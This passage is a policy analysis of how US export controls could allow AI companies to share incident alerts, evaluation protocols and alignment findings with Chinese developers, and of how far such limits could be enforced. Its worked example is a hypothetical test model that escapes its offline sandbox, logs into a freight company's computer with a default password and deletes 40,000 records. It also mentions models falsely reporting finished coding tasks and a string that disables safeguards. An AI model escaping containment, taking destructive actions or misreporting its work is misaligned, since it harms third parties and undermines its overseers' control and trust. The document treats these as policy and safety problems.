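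As an illustration, a narrow exception could let companies share three kinds of information, limited to what the recipient needs to reduce the danger. The first is alerts about AI incidents or hazards that could cause serious harm outside the company's own systems. An alert could give the date and place, the type and severity of harm, the systems affected, what the AI system did, how others can detect the same problem, how to contain or repair it, and whom to contact. The company could send alerts to anyone who operates an affected system or can help contain the danger, until 90 days after it discovers the incident. The second is evaluation protocols, which could describe the danger a test measures, the time, tools and number of attempts a model gets, how graders combine scores, common faults in the test, and overall results for released models. They could also include sample questions that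 the company does not use in testing. Companies could send protocols to independent testers that BIS has named, for two years after the permission takes effect. The third is alignment findings, which could describe an unwanted behavior, how to detect it from a model's outputs, the general type of remedy, how well the remedy worked on released models, and its side effects. Companies could send findings to developers and testers that BIS has named, for one year after the permission takes effect. None of these permissions would cover model weights; source code, except a repair for software the recipient already has; training recipes, including data, rewards and settings; questions or answers from tests in use; or working attack methods. Companies would have to keep a copy of every protocol or finding they send.

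The ban on source code needs an exception for repairs because a repair is often a few lines of code. Under the specimen, developers do not receive evaluation protocols, since they could train their models on them. The permission for alignment findings ends soonest because a training idea with little commercial value one year may be worth a lot the next. The 90-day limit on alerts would push a company to publish what it knows or apply for a license once the emergency is over.

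### A report, field by field

Suppose an American company tests an unreleased model's hacking skills in March 2027. The test machines are supposed to be offline, but the open-source server that supplies their software also forwards requests to the internet. The model uses that server to get online, logs in to a Dutch freight company's computer with a default password, and deletes 40,000 booking records to make room for its tools. A developer in Beijing uses the same server software.

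The company fills in all 29 fields of the OECD template for its own records, then edits the report for Beijing. Asterisks mark the fields the OECD makes mandatory.

| OECD field | Invented entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Title* | Test agent deleted a freight company's records | Send |
| 2. Description* | Two pages, including the agent's reasoning and commands | Rewrite: the agent left through the software server, used a default password and deleted records |
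| 3. How the AI system was involved* | Direct cause, with human error in the setup | Send |
| 4. Submitter* | Head of security, with an email address | Send |
| 5–6. Date and country | March 3, 2027; Netherlands | Send |
| 7. Supporting material* | Complete log of the run | Rewrite: only the addresses the agent contacted and the names of files it left behind |
| 8. Name and version of the system | The model's internal code name | Rewrite: "an unreleased model" |
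| 9. Developer | The company's name | Send |
| 10–12. Severity*, harm type* and amount | Incident; economic; 40,000 records | Send |
| 13–14. Misuse and people affected | No misuse; one business | Send |
| 15–16. Human rights and AI principles | None; safety and digital security | Leave out, because the recipient does not need them |
| 17–20. Industry, business function, critical infrastructure and breadth of use | Freight; research and development; transportation; internal test | Send |
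| 21. Link to training data | The model practiced on 6,000 hacking exercises | Cut |
| 22. Link to the model | A new reward for persistence made it keep looking for routes | Cut |
| 23. Usage rights | Restricted access | Leave out, because the recipient does not need it |
| 24–26. Other AI systems, task and autonomy | None; hacking test; high | Send |
| 27. Action taken | Changed a server setting and retrained the model | Rewrite: only the server setting |
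| 28. Steps to reproduce | The prompt and the exact request that got out | Rewrite: a harmless check for whether a test machine can reach the internet |
| 29. Additional information | The affected versions of the server software | Send |

The company sends 19 fields unchanged, rewrites five, and omits the two that describe training and three that would not help. Two of the fields it has to rewrite, the description and the supporting material, are mandatory in the OECD template. Both accept free text, and one also accepts uploaded files. BIS therefore could not adopt the template as it stands. Editing it this way is consistent with its purpose, because Perset and colleagues want countries to exchange reports without overriding security or intellectual property laws.

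The Beijing developer can still use the remaining report to see whether it runs an affected version, try the harmless check, change the setting and search its own logs for similar escapes. An engineer could probably do most of this in an afternoon. But the developer would not learn why the model was so persistent, so the report would help it secure its test machines without helping it make its own model safer.

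The company could safely explain causes that lie in the test itself. AISI found that in some of its runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the intended scope. This finding gives other testers a good reason to check that their tasks are solvable, and it reveals nothing about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

### Hard cases

The draft is too strict for some interpretability results. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity inside an unreleased American model that appears whenever it lies. The draft would let them share only ways to detect lying from the model's outputs, so they could not describe the pattern, even if it also appears in an open-weight Chinese model. Describing it in the Chinese model would reveal little about the American model's design. BIS could therefore permit results that the company has reproduced on a model the recipient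 already has. A reviewer could still miss an insight that leads to a cheaper design, as the work on induction heads did.

A safety method that also improves performance is easier to classify but harder to share usefully. For example, training might stop a model from falsely reporting that it has finished a programming task and also help it finish more of them. The company could name the general type of remedy and report the results, but not explain how to do the training. BIS could relax this by letting the company test an open-weight model's general ability before and after applying the method, and share the full method if the score rose by less than 1 percent. But twenty methods that each raised the score by 1 percent would raise it by about 22 percent if their effects multiplied, so BIS would also need a yearly limit. A method that barely helps a small open-weight model might also help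 a large one much more.

Warning a developer about a flaw shared by many models can also give it the means to attack them. Suppose an American company discovers a string of characters that switches off the safeguards in most language models. The specimen lets the company describe the type of flaw and how to block it, but not send the string, so a Chinese developer could not check whether its repair worked. If the developer has released its model's weights, the American company can run the attack on its own computers before and after the repair, and report only whether the model is vulnerable. For a closed Chinese model, the company would need online access to the model or a tester that both sides trusted.

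The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 reveal a more serious fault in the draft. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

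A definition by subject could cover these findings because they came from tests before release. A definition by purpose could cover them too, since the companies say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The specimen's ban on "working attack methods" may not be enough. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The ban would miss an unfinished method, which a recipient with enough chips might be able to finish. It should therefore also cover any unpublished method that a well-equipped recipient could plausibly complete.

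With that change, a company could tell a Chinese developer only that weaknesses exist and that it should replace its encryption. Both facts are already public, so the exception would add nothing. Even advice about the remedy can hint at where the weaknesses are. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) notes that the National Security Agency (NSA) did not identify the affected systems. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. A foreign cryptographer might use that list to guess where to look. It would be an unreliable guide, because it covers methods not approved for government use, which may lack approval for reasons unrelated to the new findings.

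Anthropic has published other cryptographic weaknesses that its models found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a July attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November the company published an attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some post-quantum standards. Breaking those standards with this attack would take far more computation than with the best earlier ones. All these results concern cryptography and came from AI models, so neither the subject nor the source can determine what is safe to share. A better test is whether the information endangers systems that people still use and cannot quickly replace. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing the encryption on their own systems until the first half of 2027.

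### Who should decide doubtful cases?

The company can decide within minutes and knows the most about its own model. But liability for export violations encourages it to withhold a harmless alert, and a commercial relationship with the recipient might encourage it to share too much.

CAISI is a better judge of technical questions than BIS, and it already has agreements with the major American labs to test their models before release, according to Karson and Koh. But BIS interprets the EAR, so a company could rely on CAISI's answer only if BIS had promised to honor it. CAISI has no published record of making such decisions, so its speed is hard to predict. Same-day answers would require staff on call. BIS's own license decisions take about two months on average.

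An outside panel could be faster than BIS, though still too slow for an emergency. Cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) in November 2026, amid online rumors that AI had made breakthroughs in breaking encryption (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Anthropic shared its lattice results with several of the group's members on November 16, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared 14 days later, which is quick for difficult mathematics. A full investigation takes longer. For example, Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to examine its hacking incidents. A panel would also have to see the sensitive material before ruling on it, and if that material needed a license, showing it to a foreign panelist could itself be a deemed export.

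For cryptography and hacking, the NSA would probably have the most influence however the rule was worded. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. The labs' private talks with the administration began in the summer, and the public warning came on December 2. The NSA might also prefer to keep a flaw secret in order to exploit it.

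The most workable arrangement would probably use a different decision-maker for each kind of information. A company could send any alert that fits the permitted fields, with a copy to CAISI, and ask CAISI for an answer within a day if unsure. CAISI could have two weeks to decide on a doubtful protocol. Alignment findings are rarely urgent, so doubtful ones could go to BIS, and no reply would count as a refusal.

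### Would a narrow exception be worth having?

A skeptic could use the specimen definition to argue that no workable definition is worth having. Everything it permits in the cryptography case is already public. Its alignment provision lets a company reveal that a type of training worked without explaining how to do it, which gives a competent lab little more than a hint. If BIS let companies share the training recipe, the provision would become useful but would also permit the leaks that worry its opponents.

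The best reply is that a warning can be valuable even if it contains very little. In the hypothetical report, the most useful details were the affected software versions and one server setting. Publishing them before everyone had fixed their systems would help attackers, and sending them privately to a listed firm may currently require a license. A four-line message could prevent a second break-in without teaching the recipient anything about training a model.

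This reply is convincing for alerts but weaker for protocols. A description of a test without its questions would help a Chinese tester write its own version, but much of that advice is already public. The skeptic is mostly right about alignment findings. BIS could keep requiring individual licenses for those, so that an official can read the whole memo before deciding.

A narrow list could also make companies more cautious than the law requires. If BIS published a list of approved fields, company lawyers might treat it as the limit on what they can send to anyone in China, even unlisted firms that can already receive some of the training methods the specimen forbids. To prevent this, BIS would need to state in the rule itself that the new permission does not restrict anything companies may already send.

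## Could the limits be enforced once the information is in China?

The United States could enforce limits on what American companies send, though it would catch careless and repeated violations far more often than a single deliberate one. It has almost no power over what a Chinese recipient does next. BIS can't inspect an idea or take it back, and Chinese law can require the recipient to report a warning to the state within two days. An exception should therefore cover only information that the United States could tolerate the Chinese government having.

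### A sender who mislabels research

An American company could abuse an exception by labeling capability research as safety work. Under the Export Control Reform Act, anyone who does this willfully faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving intent. As of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

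The civil penalty does little to deter improper releases of documents. A safety memo usually has no price, so the second figure may be zero. If BIS caught one improper release in twenty, the expected fine per release would be under $19,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which is a much more serious threat to a firm with foreign offices and data centers.

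Advance notice is the only compliance tool that can prevent a leak. In 2023, BIS created an exception for certain AI chips that required exporters to notify it 25 days before shipping them to China. A similar wait would be reasonable for an evaluation protocol but would make an incident alert useless, so a company sending an alert should instead copy CAISI on it.

The other tools work after the information has been sent. The EAR already require exporters to keep records for five years, and BIS could ask for a list of recipients and documents twice a year, as it does for some encryption exports. Auditors could then read a sample. If they read 10 percent of a company's memos and recognized disguised capability research half the time, they would have a 64 percent chance of catching a company that sent 20 such memos, but only a 5 percent chance of catching a company that sent one. Audits would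 therefore discourage repeated mislabeling, but they would probably miss a single memo, even one as revealing as the hypothetical memo about OpenAI's reasoning model.

BIS also encourages companies to report their own violations, and treats voluntary disclosure as a strong reason to reduce the penalty. This policy helps when a company discovers that an engineer attached the wrong file, but does little about a company that sent the file deliberately.

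### What BIS can detect

BIS is small for the amount of trade it regulates. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees, including about 150 special agents, and a budget of $191 million. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026, and the agency's 2027 request seeks to strengthen enforcement further, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's trade bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). More agents would help with smuggled chips, but they might not know whether a memo about training rewards was safety research.

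BIS would have to borrow CAISI's engineers to judge such memos. But CAISI's agreements with AI companies are voluntary, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes, and CAISI would be helping to audit the same companies whose cooperation it needs for its tests.

There have been few enforcement cases involving technology, and the best-known ones involved commercial dealings that left records. In 2023, 3D Systems agreed to pay BIS about $2.8 million in a case that included emailing customers' blueprints and specifications to China to get price quotes. In 2025, the chip-design software company Cadence pleaded guilty over sales to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. A safety memo sent electronically and free of charge creates no invoice and doesn't pass through customs, and the sender doesn't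 have to file the usual export declaration.

Even companies can miss information leaving their own networks. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. Google didn't discover the uploads until December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Google had strong reason to look for theft, but a company that approved an improper release would have little reason to report itself.

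The estimates below are rough judgments, and they assume that BIS requires companies to keep copies and audits some of them.

| Violation | What could reveal it | Chance that BIS finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a protocol to a recipient BIS has not approved | The company's records | Fairly good |
| Attaching model weights or forbidden source code | The company's copy of the message | Fairly good |
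| Describing a training recipe as a "general type of remedy" | An expert who reads the memo closely | Modest |
| Adding the missing details in a phone call | A witness | Poor |
| Sending the memo from a personal account | Company monitoring or a witness | Poor |
| Passing a lawful memo to a Chinese military laboratory | Intelligence, or a marked copy that turns up | Very poor |

Audits would probably miss a phone call or the use of a personal account, but a witness could report either one, so BIS might gain more from protecting and paying whistleblowers than from asking for longer reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a whistleblower reward program at BIS. Its sponsors had chip smuggling in mind, but the program could also encourage an engineer to come forward after hearing a colleague explain a secret training method on a call.

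### Why inspections don't work for knowledge

A Chinese recipient can misuse information that an American company was right to send. BIS tries to prevent the misuse of physical goods with end-use checks, in which an American official visits a factory in China to confirm that a licensed machine is there and is being used as the buyer said it would be. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and takes part in them. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a firm on the Unverified List if Beijing prevents a check for 60 days, and to move it to the Entity List after another 60.

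A similar visit to check on a memo would be almost pointless. Unlike a machine, a memo can stay in the recipient's files while a military laboratory reads a copy. Even if every copy were deleted, the engineers would remember what they had read. If a method from the memo influences their next model, an inspector can't tell from the model's weights where the method came from. And if the developer publishes those weights, people who never saw the memo also benefit.

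The EAR still apply to the memo after it arrives. If a Beijing firm gives unpublished technology to a Chinese army laboratory, that is an in-country transfer, which can need a license just as an export can. But BIS usually penalizes a foreign firm by adding it to the Entity List, and the exception would matter most for firms already on the list, such as Zhipu. To deter them, BIS would have to threaten something harsher, such as Treasury sanctions, which would be a large step to take over one memo.

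BIS could require the recipient to agree to an audit, but Chinese law might stop the recipient from complying. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Beijing has also become more willing to challenge foreign investigations. On August 19, 2026, its Justice Ministry found that the European Union had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction over Chinese entities while investigating the retailer JD.com, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心. Beijing would probably object more strongly to an American demand to search Zhipu's email.

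### Lessons from Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft's Active Protections Program, which began in 2008, has had Chinese members for years. Through the program, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its software shortly before it releases the fixes, so that they can protect their customers sooner. Members sign nondisclosure agreements.

In March 2012, attack code for a serious Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognized a data packet in the code as his own, and the code also contained a label that seemed to come from Microsoft's security team. These accidental marks pointed to a leak from the program. About seven weeks later, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its nondisclosure agreement, but the code was already public and could not be withdrawn.

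In July 2025, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organizations. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for some of the attacks and investigated whether the program had leaked again. It has not publicly shown that there was a leak, but it stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members now receive a general written description when the fix is released.

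This history suggests how well the available substitutes for inspection would work for AI:

- Written assurances are cheap and have some precedent. One existing license exception lets companies send certain technology to friendlier countries only after the recipient promises in writing not to release it to nationals of countries such as China. A promise from a Chinese developer would make its duties clear and give the sender grounds to stop, but DPTech had made a promise too.
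- Staged release limits what a single breach can cost. A company could send a description of a test, wait to see how the recipient handles it, and send sample questions later. This works for protocols, which can wait. An alert has to include the repair from the start.
- Marked copies help to identify a leaker if the leaked text surfaces. A company could change the wording slightly for each recipient, though a careful recipient could paraphrase the memo, and a military laboratory would have no reason to publish it.

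A mark can be more useful in a test. Suppose an American company writes 200 questions of similar difficulty, gives a random 100 to a Chinese tester, and keeps the rest. If a Chinese model would normally get about half right, its scores on the two sets should usually differ by a few points. A score at least 14 points higher on the shared set would happen by chance about one time in forty, so it would suggest that someone had trained the model on the leaked questions. With an open-weight model, the company could run this comparison on its own computers. The method would not detect a developer that used the questions only as inspiration for its own training tasks.

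The threat of being cut off deters a recipient from breaching the limits only if it values the information it would lose. For example, if a developer expects three more years of useful information and thinks a breach has a 20 percent chance of discovery, its expected loss is 20 percent of three years, or about seven months of information. The developer would gain from any breach worth more to it than that. The threat is even weaker if Beijing orders the breach, because the developer then has little choice.

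### What Chinese law requires of a recipient

Since September 2021, China's rules on software vulnerabilities have required a company that discovers or learns of a security flaw in its own network product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The report must name the product and the affected versions and describe the flaw's technical features and likely harm. The duty applies even if the company heard about the flaw from an American competitor that asked it to keep it confidential.

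In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council found that the ministry shares these reports with China's national cyber emergency team. That team shares flaws with partners that include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Their research shows that intelligence officers can get the reports, but not that they have turned a particular report into an attack.

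Beijing punishes firms that report security flaws to foreigners without also telling the ministry. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business followed good security practice by privately reporting a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended Alibaba from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw. A Chinese developer that remembers this will probably report an American alert to the ministry quickly, even if it isn't sure that it has to.

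The reporting duty doesn't cover every alert. It falls on the company that provides the product, so a Beijing developer that only uses a faulty open-source server may have no duty to report the flaw, although the rules encourage it to. If the developer has built the server into its own product, it probably must report the flaw. It is less clear whether a way around a model's safeguards counts as a flaw in a network product. China's national vulnerability database has issued a warning about Claude, which suggests that officials think the database covers AI products. If an alert reveals that the developer itself has suffered a serious cyber incident, separate rules in force since November 2025 may give it only hours to report.

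The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn of that work secret. Chinese officials say foreigners exaggerate the law, and the United States also compels companies to help its intelligence agencies. But a Chinese firm, unlike an American one, has no independent court in which to resist a request. It could sign a promise in good faith not to share a memo with the military, break the promise under orders, and be unable to tell the American sender.

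The company should therefore write every alert as if the Chinese government would read it. If the alert concerns an unrepaired flaw, the company should first tell whoever maintains the software and try to have a repair ready within two days of warning anyone in China. If an attack is already under way, it can send the setting that blocks the attack without explaining why it works. Someone skilled could still work out the flaw from the fix, but that would take time.

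Other alerts do little harm if Chinese officials read them. If thieves have stolen a model, or a test machine is misconfigured, the United States would probably want Chinese officials to know and to warn other Chinese companies. The two-day rule mainly affects alerts that would help an attacker.

### China's own draft controls

China is also deciding which AI knowledge may leave the country. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions among the 40, which also cover biomedicine and solar power. Exporting a restricted technology requires a license. Companies can export unlisted technology freely but must register the contract, according to the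 ministry's explanation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

*Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes the numerical thresholds from the draft's annex. The table adds other AI items that the ministries or news reports have described.

| Technology | Treatment | Threshold or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Largest models | License | At least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-10 place on major public tests at the time of export |
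| Advanced agents | License | Splitting a task into at least 20 steps, at least 60 agents working at once, at least 200 tools |
| AI chip design and packaging | License | Designs at 14 nanometers or below, and advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters | License | More than 10,000 accelerator chips |
| Models trained on "important data" | License | Any size |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | License | Methods of finding flaws |
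| Models trained on "core data" | Ban | Models that a company then offers as a service |
| AI-driven malicious code | Ban | Methods of generating and altering it |
| Agents for highly sensitive settings | Ban | Settings such as national defense and critical infrastructure |

The 10^26 figure matches the one in the American rule on model weights that BIS rescinded in November. The draft names no models, but its parameter threshold would already affect leading Chinese developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

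The draft does not restrict online services. A Chinese company could keep offering a restricted model abroad through an app, a website or a programming interface, but would need a license to install it on a foreign customer's machines. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A new open-source release of a restricted model would need an automatic license, though some descriptions of the draft loosely call such releases exempt. The ministry says it would issue the license almost as soon as a company files.

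One duty took effect on the day of publication. Until the ministries adopt a final catalogue, exporters must register on a government website before sending any listed technology abroad. *Beijing's Turn* stresses that registration is not a license. Registration seems to be quick so far. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that on October 22, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with state television said two developers had finished the process. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day.

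Comments on the draft closed on November 15. The ministries had published no amended version by October 28, and judging by the last revision, a final one could take months. In that revision, the ministries proposed new controls on battery technology in January 2025, closed comments at the start of February, and adopted the changes in July. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the resulting list, which the October draft would amend. At the same pace, the AI controls would become final around the end of April 2027. The thresholds could change before then, so an American company hoping to receive technical material from China should check the current text.

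### Could a Chinese developer send safety information back?

A Chinese developer could lawfully send back some safety information, but Chinese law creates obstacles at several of the same points as American law. A short alert with no technical detail would be the easiest to send. China's technology rules cover transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a free warning in an emergency may not count as any of these. A standing agreement to exchange alerts looks more like technical cooperation, so the developer might have to register it.

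An alert about a software flaw is harder to share abroad. The 2021 rules forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organization other than the product's provider. If Zhipu found a flaw in software made by Anthropic, it could tell Anthropic but not OpenAI or Google until the flaw became public, even if both used the same software.

Hacking tests would probably face the strictest treatment on both sides. A Chinese protocol that shows how to use AI to find software flaws could need a license under China's draft, and one that generates malicious code could fall under the ban. A test for deception does not resemble any of the items in the table. An alignment finding falls between these two cases. If Moonshot explained how it had trained Kimi K3 to stop hiding mistakes, officials could treat the explanation as technology for a restricted model. Moonshot could avoid much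 of the problem by publishing the method with the model's weights, because China's draft, like the EAR, restricts public release less than a private message to one foreign company.

Chinese officials might be especially cautious about unreleased systems. Reuters reported in July that authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A report on how an unreleased model escaped its test environment would reveal some of what those restrictions would protect.

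According to 谢 and 黄, the draft does provide automatic licenses for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards, so some protocols could be exchanged through a formal research project or standards body. In biomedicine, automatic licensing would also cover exports needed for public health emergencies and humanitarian relief. The ministry's explanation mentions no equivalent for AI emergencies, even though it says China wants to work with other countries on the risk of losing control of AI. American negotiators could ask Beijing to add one and offer a parallel US exception for alerts.

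The case for making a US exception depend on such a step is that it would give Beijing a reason to act and answer members of Congress who object to helping Chinese companies for nothing. Information from Chinese developers could also be valuable, since the best open-weight hacking model is Chinese and its developer may see some dangers first.

A strict reciprocity condition would be a mistake for alerts. An American company warns a Chinese developer because an accident there could harm people elsewhere, and that reason holds even if the developer never replies. The alert in the earlier worked cases passed the break-even test without counting any benefit from information coming back. A strict condition would also let Beijing stop American warnings by refusing to license Chinese ones, perhaps in a dispute over chips, and the developer in danger would have no say in that decision.

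Reciprocity makes more sense for evaluation protocols, where the benefit is smaller and there is time to bargain. BIS could require a Chinese tester to report how a shared protocol performed, including any faults, before the American company sent the next one. The reports would help the company improve the protocol and show that the recipient had used it for safety. If Chinese officials blocked the reports, BIS could stop exports of further protocols and let the alerts continue.
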